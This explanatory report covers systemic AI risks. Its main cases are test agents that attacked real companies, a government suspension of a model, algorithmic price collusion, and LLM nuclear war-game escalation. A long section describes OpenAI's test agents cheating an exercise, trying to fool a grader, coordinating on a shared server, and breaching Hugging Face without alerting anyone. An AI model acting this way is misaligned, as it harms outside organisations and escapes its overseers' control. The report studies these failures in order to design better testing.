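Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and the company found them on 23 and 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had detected anything. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that Anthropic found the attacks "because they started looking for them". Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

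The attacks were hard to find because they were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that a model had attacked a real organisation in six of them, or about one in 23,500. An employee who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing an attack. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run, and ordinary security software is little help because it flags nearly everything in a hacking exercise. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to test a model, which leaves little time for careful reading.

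After finding the problem, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case on 29 July. OpenAI's disclosure had therefore led, through a competitor and a shared supplier, to the discovery eight days later of a second incident with OpenAI's models.

### One cause or several?

Irregular told Martin that the companies had all experienced "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and its later article traces the issue to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved a name that matched a real company's. According to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several break-ins sound like one.

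The accounts are easier to reconcile if the open connection was the common cause and the models took different routes from there. None of the models in these exercises could have reached a real company without the connection, but each still needed something to lead it outside, such as a familiar name, a missing package or a target it couldn't reach. If Irregular had chosen a better fictional name, it would have prevented Anthropic's first incident and the one OpenAI described, but not Anthropic's other two.

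Several mistakes then left the common cause uncorrected. Anthropic acknowledges that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the logs as they came in and read more of the transcripts. Each developer had relied on its supplier to keep the exercise closed, so competing developers had the same gap in their checks.

A list of incidents by company would therefore be misleading, because it would look like repeated, independent evidence that AI models escape from tests, when much of it came from one open connection. The models responded to that connection differently, however: Opus 4.7 carried on after it recognised a real system, while the newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference suggests that a shared fault gives models the same opportunity without fully determining what they do with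 it.

A testing firm could also spread a wrong judgement without any break-in. If an open internet connection let models look up solutions, every developer using the test would overestimate its model's skill, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal the error. A fault that made the exercises too hard would be worse, because several developers could conclude that their models were too weak to need strong safeguards. Hiring a second testing firm would help only if that firm built its own exercises, and there are few firms to choose from.

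### A supplier that stops by order

Customers can also lose access to a shared model that has no technical fault. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would cut off every customer that day. A US official confirmed that the Department of Commerce had issued the order under its export control powers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

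The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access as well. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the exploit.

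This is Anthropic's explanation, and the company had a strong incentive to play down the danger. But the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so outsiders have little from the government to compare with Anthropic's account. The order does show one advantage of central supply. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared, they could have removed it from the market within hours, which they could not do with an open-weight model.

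The case shows that having several suppliers may not protect a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Fable 5 through their clouds. A company that bought it from all three would have been safe from a failure at any one cloud, but the order cut off access through all three at once.

A second developer's model would have been a better backup in June, but it might not be in every such case. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and argued that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to every developer. If they did, a customer that used models from two American developers could lose both for the same legal reason.

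The evidence on what users did is mostly anecdotal. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Willison made one last successful request before his software began receiving "not found" errors. Vercel, which offers programmers access to many models through one gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know if or when the model would return. Anthropic's older models still worked, so customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 if their software allowed it. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few companies had probably rebuilt important work around it. The same order against a model in use for a year would probably have done far more damage.

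The restored model was also slightly different because Anthropic had added a filter. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested its product on 11 June would have had to test it again in July. McCann (2026) therefore warned businesses in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* not to expect a simple return to normal.

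Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft an industry scale for the severity of such bypasses. It would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale could make sudden orders less likely. But if it underrated some kind of attack, every company that used it might dismiss the same warning.

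### When one repair protects everyone

Many small suppliers would not necessarily be safer than a few big ones. A large supplier can afford a full-time security team, and with thousands of customers it repeatedly sees attacks that a small firm would see at most once. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, which protected everyone who might have installed it later. Anthropic's new filter reached all Fable 5 users without any action by them. Irregular could disable its faulty test for every client at once, whereas ten small testing firms with the same fault would each have had to find it.

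Whether these benefits outweigh the danger of a shared failure depends partly on how harm grows with the number of users who lose service at once. Suppose 100 clinics each run their own AI system, and each system has a 5% chance of being down on a given day. On average, five clinics are without AI each day. If they all move to a central supplier that is down on 1% of days, all 100 lose service together on those days, but the daily average falls to one. If each clinic's outage does the same amount of harm, central supply causes one-fifth as much harm on average.

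But patients from a closed clinic can usually go to another one, unless that is closed too. So suppose harm grows with the square of the number of closed clinics, making ten closures 100 times as bad as one. The average daily harm is then about 30 with separate systems and 100 with the central supplier, because all 100 clinics close together on one day in a hundred. To match the separate systems, the supplier could be down on no more than 0.3% of days, which would make it about 17 times as reliable as they are, instead of five times.

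Large suppliers with good security can still cause outages by mistake. On 20 February 2026, some of Cloudflare's customers became unreachable after the company changed how it managed their internet addresses. No attacker was involved (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

A shared supplier's ability to fix every customer's system with a single repair stops being an advantage when a fault spreads through the same channel. In June 2025, Google Cloud sent out policy data with unintended blank fields. According to Google's incident report, which Willison quotes, its systems copied the data around the world within seconds. In each region, a program that checks customers' usage limits then read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly. Having separate regions might contain the damage from a storm, but it didn't help here because every region ran the same program on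 the same faulty data.

The best-known failure of this kind came in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. BriefGlance's *AI's Meteoric Rise Reshapes Global Business Risk Landscape in 2026* cites the outage as a reminder that dependence on one provider can paralyse global operations.

Suppliers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a small share of customers first and waiting to see what breaks. Meanwhile, attackers may use the old flaw against customers who are still waiting. AI is likely to make it harder to choose between caution and speed. Teleborsa notes that AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes many organisations to update the same systems at the same time. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, a supplier may feel it has no time for a cautious rollout.

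Customers can instead keep a second supplier ready. Gallagher and colleagues report that after the July attack, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to investigate and repair the damage because it couldn't rely on an American one. But a backup costs money even when nobody needs it, and a company that has never tested its backup on real work may avoid an outage but get a wrong judgement from the backup.

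There may also be too little spare capacity for everyone to switch suppliers. Suppose one supplier meets 60% of the demand for AI, and another meets 40% and can increase its output by a fifth. If the first fails, the second can take on demand equal to 8% of the market, leaving 52% unmet. Even if each of the first supplier's customers had successfully tested the second as a backup, many could still lose service because they would all be switching to it at once.

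## What can go wrong when many AI systems act on one another?

Two AI systems with no common supplier and no faults can still cause harm through the way they respond to each other. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call this emergent behaviour, meaning that a group does something nobody could deduce from its members individually. They add that a group can behave badly even when each member behaves well. A model of arms races from the first half of the twentieth century shows how this can happen with only two members.

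### Why stability belongs to the pair

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, drove ambulances in the First World War and later tried to describe arms races mathematically. He used two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first side reacts to the second side's arms, and l measures the reverse. a and b measure restraint, such as the burden of paying for weapons, which increases as a side acquires more arms. g and h are grievances that push each side to arm regardless of what its rival does. All six are positive in this version. The same equations can describe two AI systems if x and y represent, for example, how aggressively each one sells shares.

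Suppose the second side's arms rise by 1 and stay there. The first side builds up until restraint balances the new threat, which leaves its arms k/a higher than before. The second side then adds l/b times that increase in response, so one full circuit multiplies the original rise by kl/ab. The two sides settle if that number is below 1 (that is, if ab exceeds kl), because each circuit adds less than the one before, and both keep growing if it is above 1.

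With a and b both set to 1, only the reactions matter:

| First system's reaction (k) | Second system's reaction (l) | k × l | What the pair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.88 | Settles |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.12 | Grows without limit |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 | Settles |

The first system is the same in the first two rows, but if both grievances equal 1, it settles at a level of 15 with one partner and never settles with the other, which reacts more strongly. That stronger reaction alone doesn't explain the failure to settle, because in the third row the same partner is paired with a calmer system and the two settle.

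Both systems in the unstable pair would pass if tested alone. When a tester holds the rival's level fixed, restraint always offsets the reaction eventually and the system settles, even with a reaction of 1.4.

A regulator could try to solve this by limiting how strongly each system reacts, but the safe limit depends on how many systems there are. If every system's reaction is weaker than its restraint, every possible pair is stable. But three systems that each react at 0.6 to both of the others are unstable, because a rise in all three causes a further rise 1.2 times as large. A limit that was safe for two companies' systems would fail when a third company deployed one.

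How fast the levels rise also matters. In the unstable pair, they eventually double about every 12 units of time. The unit might be a year for two navies, which leaves decades for diplomacy, but it might be a second for two trading programs, whose levels would then double about every 12 seconds.

Richardson's equations are very simple, and they leave out the fact that states run out of money and that leaders can see where a race is heading. Richardson saw them as a description of what people would do if they didn't stop to think. The equations prove that two systems can pass separate tests and still be unstable together, but not that this happens often.

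### Runaway prices and quiet collusion

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), he traced the prices to the sellers' pricing programs. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and planned to buy the rival's if an order came in. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate, a $50 book reaches about $24 million after 55 rounds.

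The mistake was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, but a similar loop in the stock market did harm. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced part of the fall to an investment fund's selling program. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

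That rule is cautious when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, as it usually does. In this case, high-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. An automatic five-second halt in trading broke the loop. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash to blame on the fund, but its program's rule was dangerous only because of how the other programs responded to its orders.

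All of these programs followed fixed rules. AI trading agents could react to a wider range of events, and they could all sell at once because they interpret the news the same way. Darius and colleagues include such herding in a scenario about AI agents that trade electricity. They constructed the scenario to identify risks, so it isn't evidence of how often herding happens.

Interaction can also keep prices too steady. If two shops each learn that a price cut brings a quick reply from the other, both may stop cutting, and customers pay more even though the owners never spoke. This is called tacit collusion, and there is some evidence of it from German petrol stations, which gained access to automatic pricing software in about 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) compared profit margins before and after stations seemed to adopt the software. In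 places with two competing stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it, so a study of one station's software would have found nothing wrong. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how prices moved, which makes the finding less secure than if they had used the stations' own records.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents built on GPT-4 ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Every round, each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for later rounds and set a new price. The agents couldn't message each other. They were told to seek high long-run profits, with no mention of collusion. In the standard version of this market, a product that costs 1 to make sells for about 1.47 if the firms compete fully and 1.93 if they act as a monopoly.

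The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and a small change in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Prices came closer to the monopoly level when the instructions included a warning against undermining profitability than when they included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The agents' notes suggested that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war. Before pairing the agents, the researchers had confirmed that one agent alone could find the most profitable price. That skill, which would count in the model's favour in an ordinary test, helped both firms overcharge.

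GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment did not allow new competitors to enter and undercut the existing two. Newer models may collude more skilfully, or recognise the pattern and avoid it. The German petrol study gives some reason to think the result could apply outside the laboratory, though the software it examined was not a language model.

### Simulated crises

States want AI in military planning for the speed and advantage already described. No publicly known crisis has escalated because AI systems on opposing sides reacted to each other, so the evidence comes entirely from simulations.

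In the first well-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had AI agents control eight fictional nations for 14 turns. All eight agents in a game ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the game with five models that are now several generations old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training) and three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. On each turn, the agents chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack.

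All five models escalated in some games, including games that began peacefully, and the nations tended to build up arms in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare. The model without safety training was the most violent. Since the agents in each game were copies of the same model, the study couldn't show how one developer's model would react to another's.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a leader could promise restraint and still attack. Actions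 ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the player intended.

In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, so in Richardson's terms both reaction coefficients were high.

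The 95% figure may not carry over to real crises. The models were playing parts in a story, with no lives at stake, and they had learned from many novels, films and strategy books in which nuclear crises get worse. Giving players a ladder of nuclear options also encourages them to use it. The result depended on the rules as well. GPT-5.2 was restrained and tended to lose when a game had no time limit, but it escalated steeply when it faced a deadline, so calling it cautious would be accurate only for the games without one.

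Human comparisons are imperfect, but they suggest that the models differ from people. Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that officials and experts in American war games during the Cold War were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, though those games had different rules and scenarios from Payne's. For a more direct comparison, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had older language models simulate teams facing the same choices. People and models broadly agreed on many decisions, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

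The most important objection is that a model playing a president in a game has far more power than any model is likely to get. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But if each side's AI reads the other's movements and recommends a slightly stronger response, two presidents who usually accept the advice will still escalate in much the same way, only more slowly. They may also have less time to think. *AI Arms and Influence* cites earlier arguments that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that keep a nuclear standoff stable. It also cites experiments suggesting that a threat may be more credible if it is backed by an automated system, because people have less power to call it off. A state could therefore have a reason to give up some human control.

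The simulations suggest that a model's restraint depends on its opponent and its deadline, which a test with a fixed list of questions would not measure. They don't predict how a real crisis would end.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to make. The main sources are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

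OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a known software flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI turned off its customer safeguards for the test and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Of the agents that later took part in the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

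Some exercises were impossible because the flaw didn't allow the required attack. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. All the agents could fetch software from the same internal server and leave traces on it that other agents could see.

There had been warnings. On 12 May, an agent in a training exercise needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this. A security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI repaired the security flaws it found and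 replaced the server, which erased the messages. It restarted the exercises on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incidents had grasped how significant the agents' communication was.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without solving the exercise.

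Agents had obtained a flag by cheating, but they didn't simply submit it. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would check the record of their work and reject the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't have.

The work became surprisingly organised. The agent that had started the board was running short of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents named owners for shared projects, called for a "hold" when they wanted others to wait, and gave one another the right to veto risky steps. After one agent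 accidentally posted under another's name, the agents introduced digital signatures. These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came.

Some agents gave up their own chances of passing their exercise to help the others. The agents were trying to learn what happened after one of them submitted its work, but each agent shut down on submitting and could not find out for itself. Agents therefore set up automatic messages that would report to the board after they shut down. An agent with little budget left might be asked to try this, sometimes under considerable pressure, even though the experiment could make it fail its own exercise.

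The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents reasoned that its servers might hold records of other hacking exercises, and that those records could reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working login details that users had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. After another agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part.

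By the end, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They never found the information they wanted about the grader. Early on 12 July, a large share stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

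Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

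### What a test of one agent would have missed

The case is an imperfect example of safe components forming an unsafe whole, because single agents were already trying to break out of their environments in May. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, and that agents trained to work together through an approved channel had learned to use improvised ones. A careful test of one agent with an impossible exercise could have revealed the cheating and the probing.

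Testing one agent alone would not have revealed what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The clearest example is the messages sent after an agent had shut down, which required another agent to receive them. A capability threshold based on one agent's score would have been too lenient for a group of 1,200. But working together also wasted effort. The agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and perpetuated the false belief about the grader, so the size of the group is a poor measure of its ability.

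Sharing also makes rare failures more dangerous. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests, the customer version's instructions and software cut an agent's tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. Suppose, using invented rates, that each agent's chance of breaking out falls from 10% to 0.1%. A tester who ran 20 separate agents would have a 98% chance of seeing none break out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one breaks out is about 70%. If the agents are isolated, probably only one or two would get out. If they can share what they find, all 1,200 may have a way out within hours. A hundredfold improvement in each agent might therefore be too small for a large group.

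OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages that drew other agents off course. It also says that its automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions in customers' products, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. That may well be right, and it's a good reason not to assume that ordinary users' agents behave this way. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. The problem began in May and returned in July on a replacement server with an empty message board, which makes it look less like a coincidence than OpenAI's description implies.

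A test of one agent also couldn't measure the influence of the others. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved with Hugging Face before one confirmed that the servers would disclose files, and over 90% were afterwards. Each new participant produced more results and more requests for help, which gave the rest more reason to join. Some agents treated the board as an authority that could approve or forbid an action. The board was a weak check because nearly all the agents ran on one model and could share its faults.

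Engineers can often estimate a power grid's risk of failure by diagramming its parts and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is not enough for AI, because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. The shared server is an example, since OpenAI's engineers had installed it to keep agents off the internet, but the agents used it to communicate with one another and to reach the internet.

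The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators examined and could remove confidential details from their report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 records, many far too long for a person to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The broad numbers are probably reliable, since they come largely from the message board itself, but the accounts of what agents intended are less certain.

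All of these agents also came from one company. They often understood one another's cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models and had similar exercises. Agents from rival developers might find it harder to cooperate, or might compete for the same server instead. That would make another attack of this kind less likely, but it wouldn't prevent the other failures, which can happen without any communication, as with the booksellers' programs on Amazon.

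## What would testing many AI systems together involve?

*Ecosystem-wide testing* means testing many AI systems together to find weaknesses they share and harm caused by their interactions. Developers, governments and researchers have each tried parts of it. A full version would take about eight steps.

Suppose six banks in one country use AI assistants to stop scams. Two banks built theirs on a model called Ash, two on Birch and two on Cedar, all from rival developers. When a customer asks to send money, the assistant reads the request and the customer's recent messages, then releases the payment, holds it or passes it to staff. Any bank that catches a new scam warns the other five. Scams that all three models miss are the worst, because then no bank warns the others.

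| Step | What it can detect | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map deployments and dependencies | Suppliers that several banks share without knowing it | Model versions, cloud regions, data feeds, payment volumes |
| 2. Run the same tests on every system | Differences in skill and safety | Cases with agreed right answers; access to every model and assistant |
| 3. Keep the result of each case | Cases that several systems get wrong | Every answer, with the version and settings behind it |
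| 4. Compare joint failures with several null models | Failures that difficulty doesn't explain | Results from step 3, plus results from unusual models and from human staff |
| 5. Give every system the same bad input, or remove a supplier | Common causes | Test copies of data feeds; a way to cut off a supplier |
| 6. Put the agents in one simulated setting | Loops, collusion and cascades | Working copies of the agents; simulated customers and tools |
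| 7. Rehearse the response with operators | Plans that conflict or take too long | Staff time; each bank's emergency plans |
| 8. Repeat after major updates | Problems that an update introduces | Notice of updates; earlier results; fresh cases |

### From a map to a count of shared mistakes

The organiser first asks each bank which version of which model it uses, where the model runs, what data it reads and how many payments it checks. Suppose the organiser learns that Ash and Birch run in the same cloud region, and that all six banks buy the same list of suspicious accounts from one company. Using three developers then gives the banks less independent protection than it seemed to, and the organiser knows which connections to cut in step 5.

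The six assistants then face the same 3,000 scams, mixed with 7,000 honest payments. The honest payments matter because an assistant that held every payment would catch every scam. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Government testers in Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine office tasks and scored safety separately from success. An agent that failed to send an email couldn't leak anything in it, so the testers left such cases out of its safety score and counted them separately. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks.

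"The same tests" can mean testing each system as deployed or testing each model at its best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends scoring every model in the same way, but adapting the prompts to each one if the aim is to find out what it can do at its best. The banks need both kinds of test. Running the six assistants exactly as customers meet them shows the risk that customers face. Also running the three bare models, each with the best instructions anyone can find for it, helps to separate a weakness in the model from a badly written instruction at one bank. The guidance also advises evaluators to keep questions private where they can, since a model that has trained on them will score too well.

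Average pass rates don't show how often two models fail on the same tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test of two anonymous models acting as agents on about 1,500 tasks. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. If both figures came from the same tasks, the two models could have failed together on anywhere from 8% to 43% of them. Finding the true figure requires results for each task. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) likewise argues that the field needs detailed results for each item.

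Old results are a poor substitute for testing every model again. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compiled past answers from 395 models to 27,842 questions, but only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

Suppose Ash misses 150 of the 3,000 scams, Birch misses 180 and Cedar misses 360, and all three miss the same 45. If their errors were independent, we would expect about one joint miss. But some scams are harder than others, so the organiser also needs a second null model that accounts for difficulty. Running the same test on older and differently trained models should help estimate how many joint misses difficulty alone would produce. If the estimate is 40, then 45 is unsurprising, but if it is 15, the three models probably have something else in common that makes them miss the same scams.

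Zinner's study, which has not been peer reviewed, supports Jo and colleagues' finding that difficulty explains much of the agreement between models. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than the models' error rates predict, median agreement was 0.498. After an adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between the models' residual errors was −0.018. The two figures use different measures, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the agreement difficulty explains. A further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions still found a small positive overlap between model families.

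Human staff can provide a further check, as the dermatologists did for skin images. If the banks' fraud investigators catch 35 of the 45 scams, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the AI systems missed them.

### What 3,000 clean tests would prove

Now suppose the three models never miss the same scam in 3,000 tests. If the true joint failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

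(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%

Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. After a clean result, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The banks would need 30,000 tests for a bound of 0.01%, and three million for a bound of one in a million.

If criminals attempt 500,000 scams a year, a bound of 0.1% allows for up to 500 that get past every model. The true rate may be much lower, but the banks can't determine that from this test.

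The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. If the organiser wrote 30 scams and reworded each one 100 times, the models may treat all 100 versions alike. The test would then amount to closer to 30 cases than 3,000, and the upper bound would be almost 10%. If all the cases came from last year's fraud reports, the bound would apply only to last year's scams.

A clean result provides even less evidence about a rare disaster, and almost none if the 3,000 cases don't include the event that would trigger it. For example, a convincing forgery of an emergency notice from the central bank might make every assistant release every payment. One such forgery could do more damage than all the ordinary scams in a year.

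Attacks need a different measure, because attackers don't choose their cases at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past all three models. A tester who tries 3,000 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it. A criminal with a program that tries 300,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it on thousands of customers. The banks should therefore measure how much effort it takes to find a method that works, and how often that method works afterwards.

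Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the rates of disasters too rare to count. One of their methods, the beta-factor model, splits a component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause. Suppose a power station has two emergency generators, and each fails to start 1% of the time. With independent failures, both would fail one time in 10,000. If 10% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the rate is:

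0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

That is about 11 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Engineers can make such an estimate without waiting for many double failures if they have good records of single failures and their causes. They can also act on it, for example by keeping the generators in separate rooms or using different fuel supplies and maintenance crews.

The banks could copy the separation more easily than the arithmetic. The 10% in a real nuclear analysis comes from long experience with similar pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has such records for Ash, Birch and Cedar, and a new version may behave differently from the version that failed before. Unlike generators, OpenAI's agents also looked for ways around their safety systems. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend that AI risk assessors estimate broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise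 probabilities.

### Shared shocks and simulated settings

The organiser can't tell what causes joint failures just by counting them, so in step 5 they plant a mistake on purpose. They mark one fraudster's account as safe in a test copy of the list of suspicious accounts and give that copy to every assistant. In a second version of the test, each assistant gets a list with a different mistake. Each bank's list has the same number of mistakes in both versions. If joint failures are more common in the first version, the shared list caused the extra failures.

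Zinner used this design to test two groups of models. Shared wrong evidence had a modest effect on the older group. Results for the newer group, tested on 100 items, were too imprecise to rule out no effect. In a separate stress test, severely conflicting instructions had a much larger effect, raising joint failures about 4.3-fold. Zinner cautions that the test doesn't measure how common such conflicts are in real use. Banks should therefore not assume that every shared input is equally dangerous, or that a small test can show that one is safe.

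Removing a supplier is simpler. The organiser cuts the test systems off from the cloud region that runs Ash and Birch, and four assistants stop. One bank's software may then release unchecked payments, while another's holds all payments until staff catch up. Both policies looked harmless when an outage was expected to affect only one bank for ten minutes.

In step 6, the assistants act on one another. Suppose each can ask other banks' assistants about an account before money is sent to it. One assistant holds a payment to an electrician and asks a second bank's assistant about the account. The second assistant treats the query as a warning and holds payments from its own bank's customers to the same electrician. The first then takes those holds as confirmation that the account is suspicious. Soon all six banks have stopped the electrician's income, though nobody has reported a scam.

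To find out whether the interaction is the cause, the organiser runs each assistant with scripted partners, then with copies of itself, and then with the other developers' assistants, repeating each version many times because agents don't always act the same way. This step has the least established practice behind it. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list attacks on groups of agents among the priorities for testing research, and describe risk management for multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

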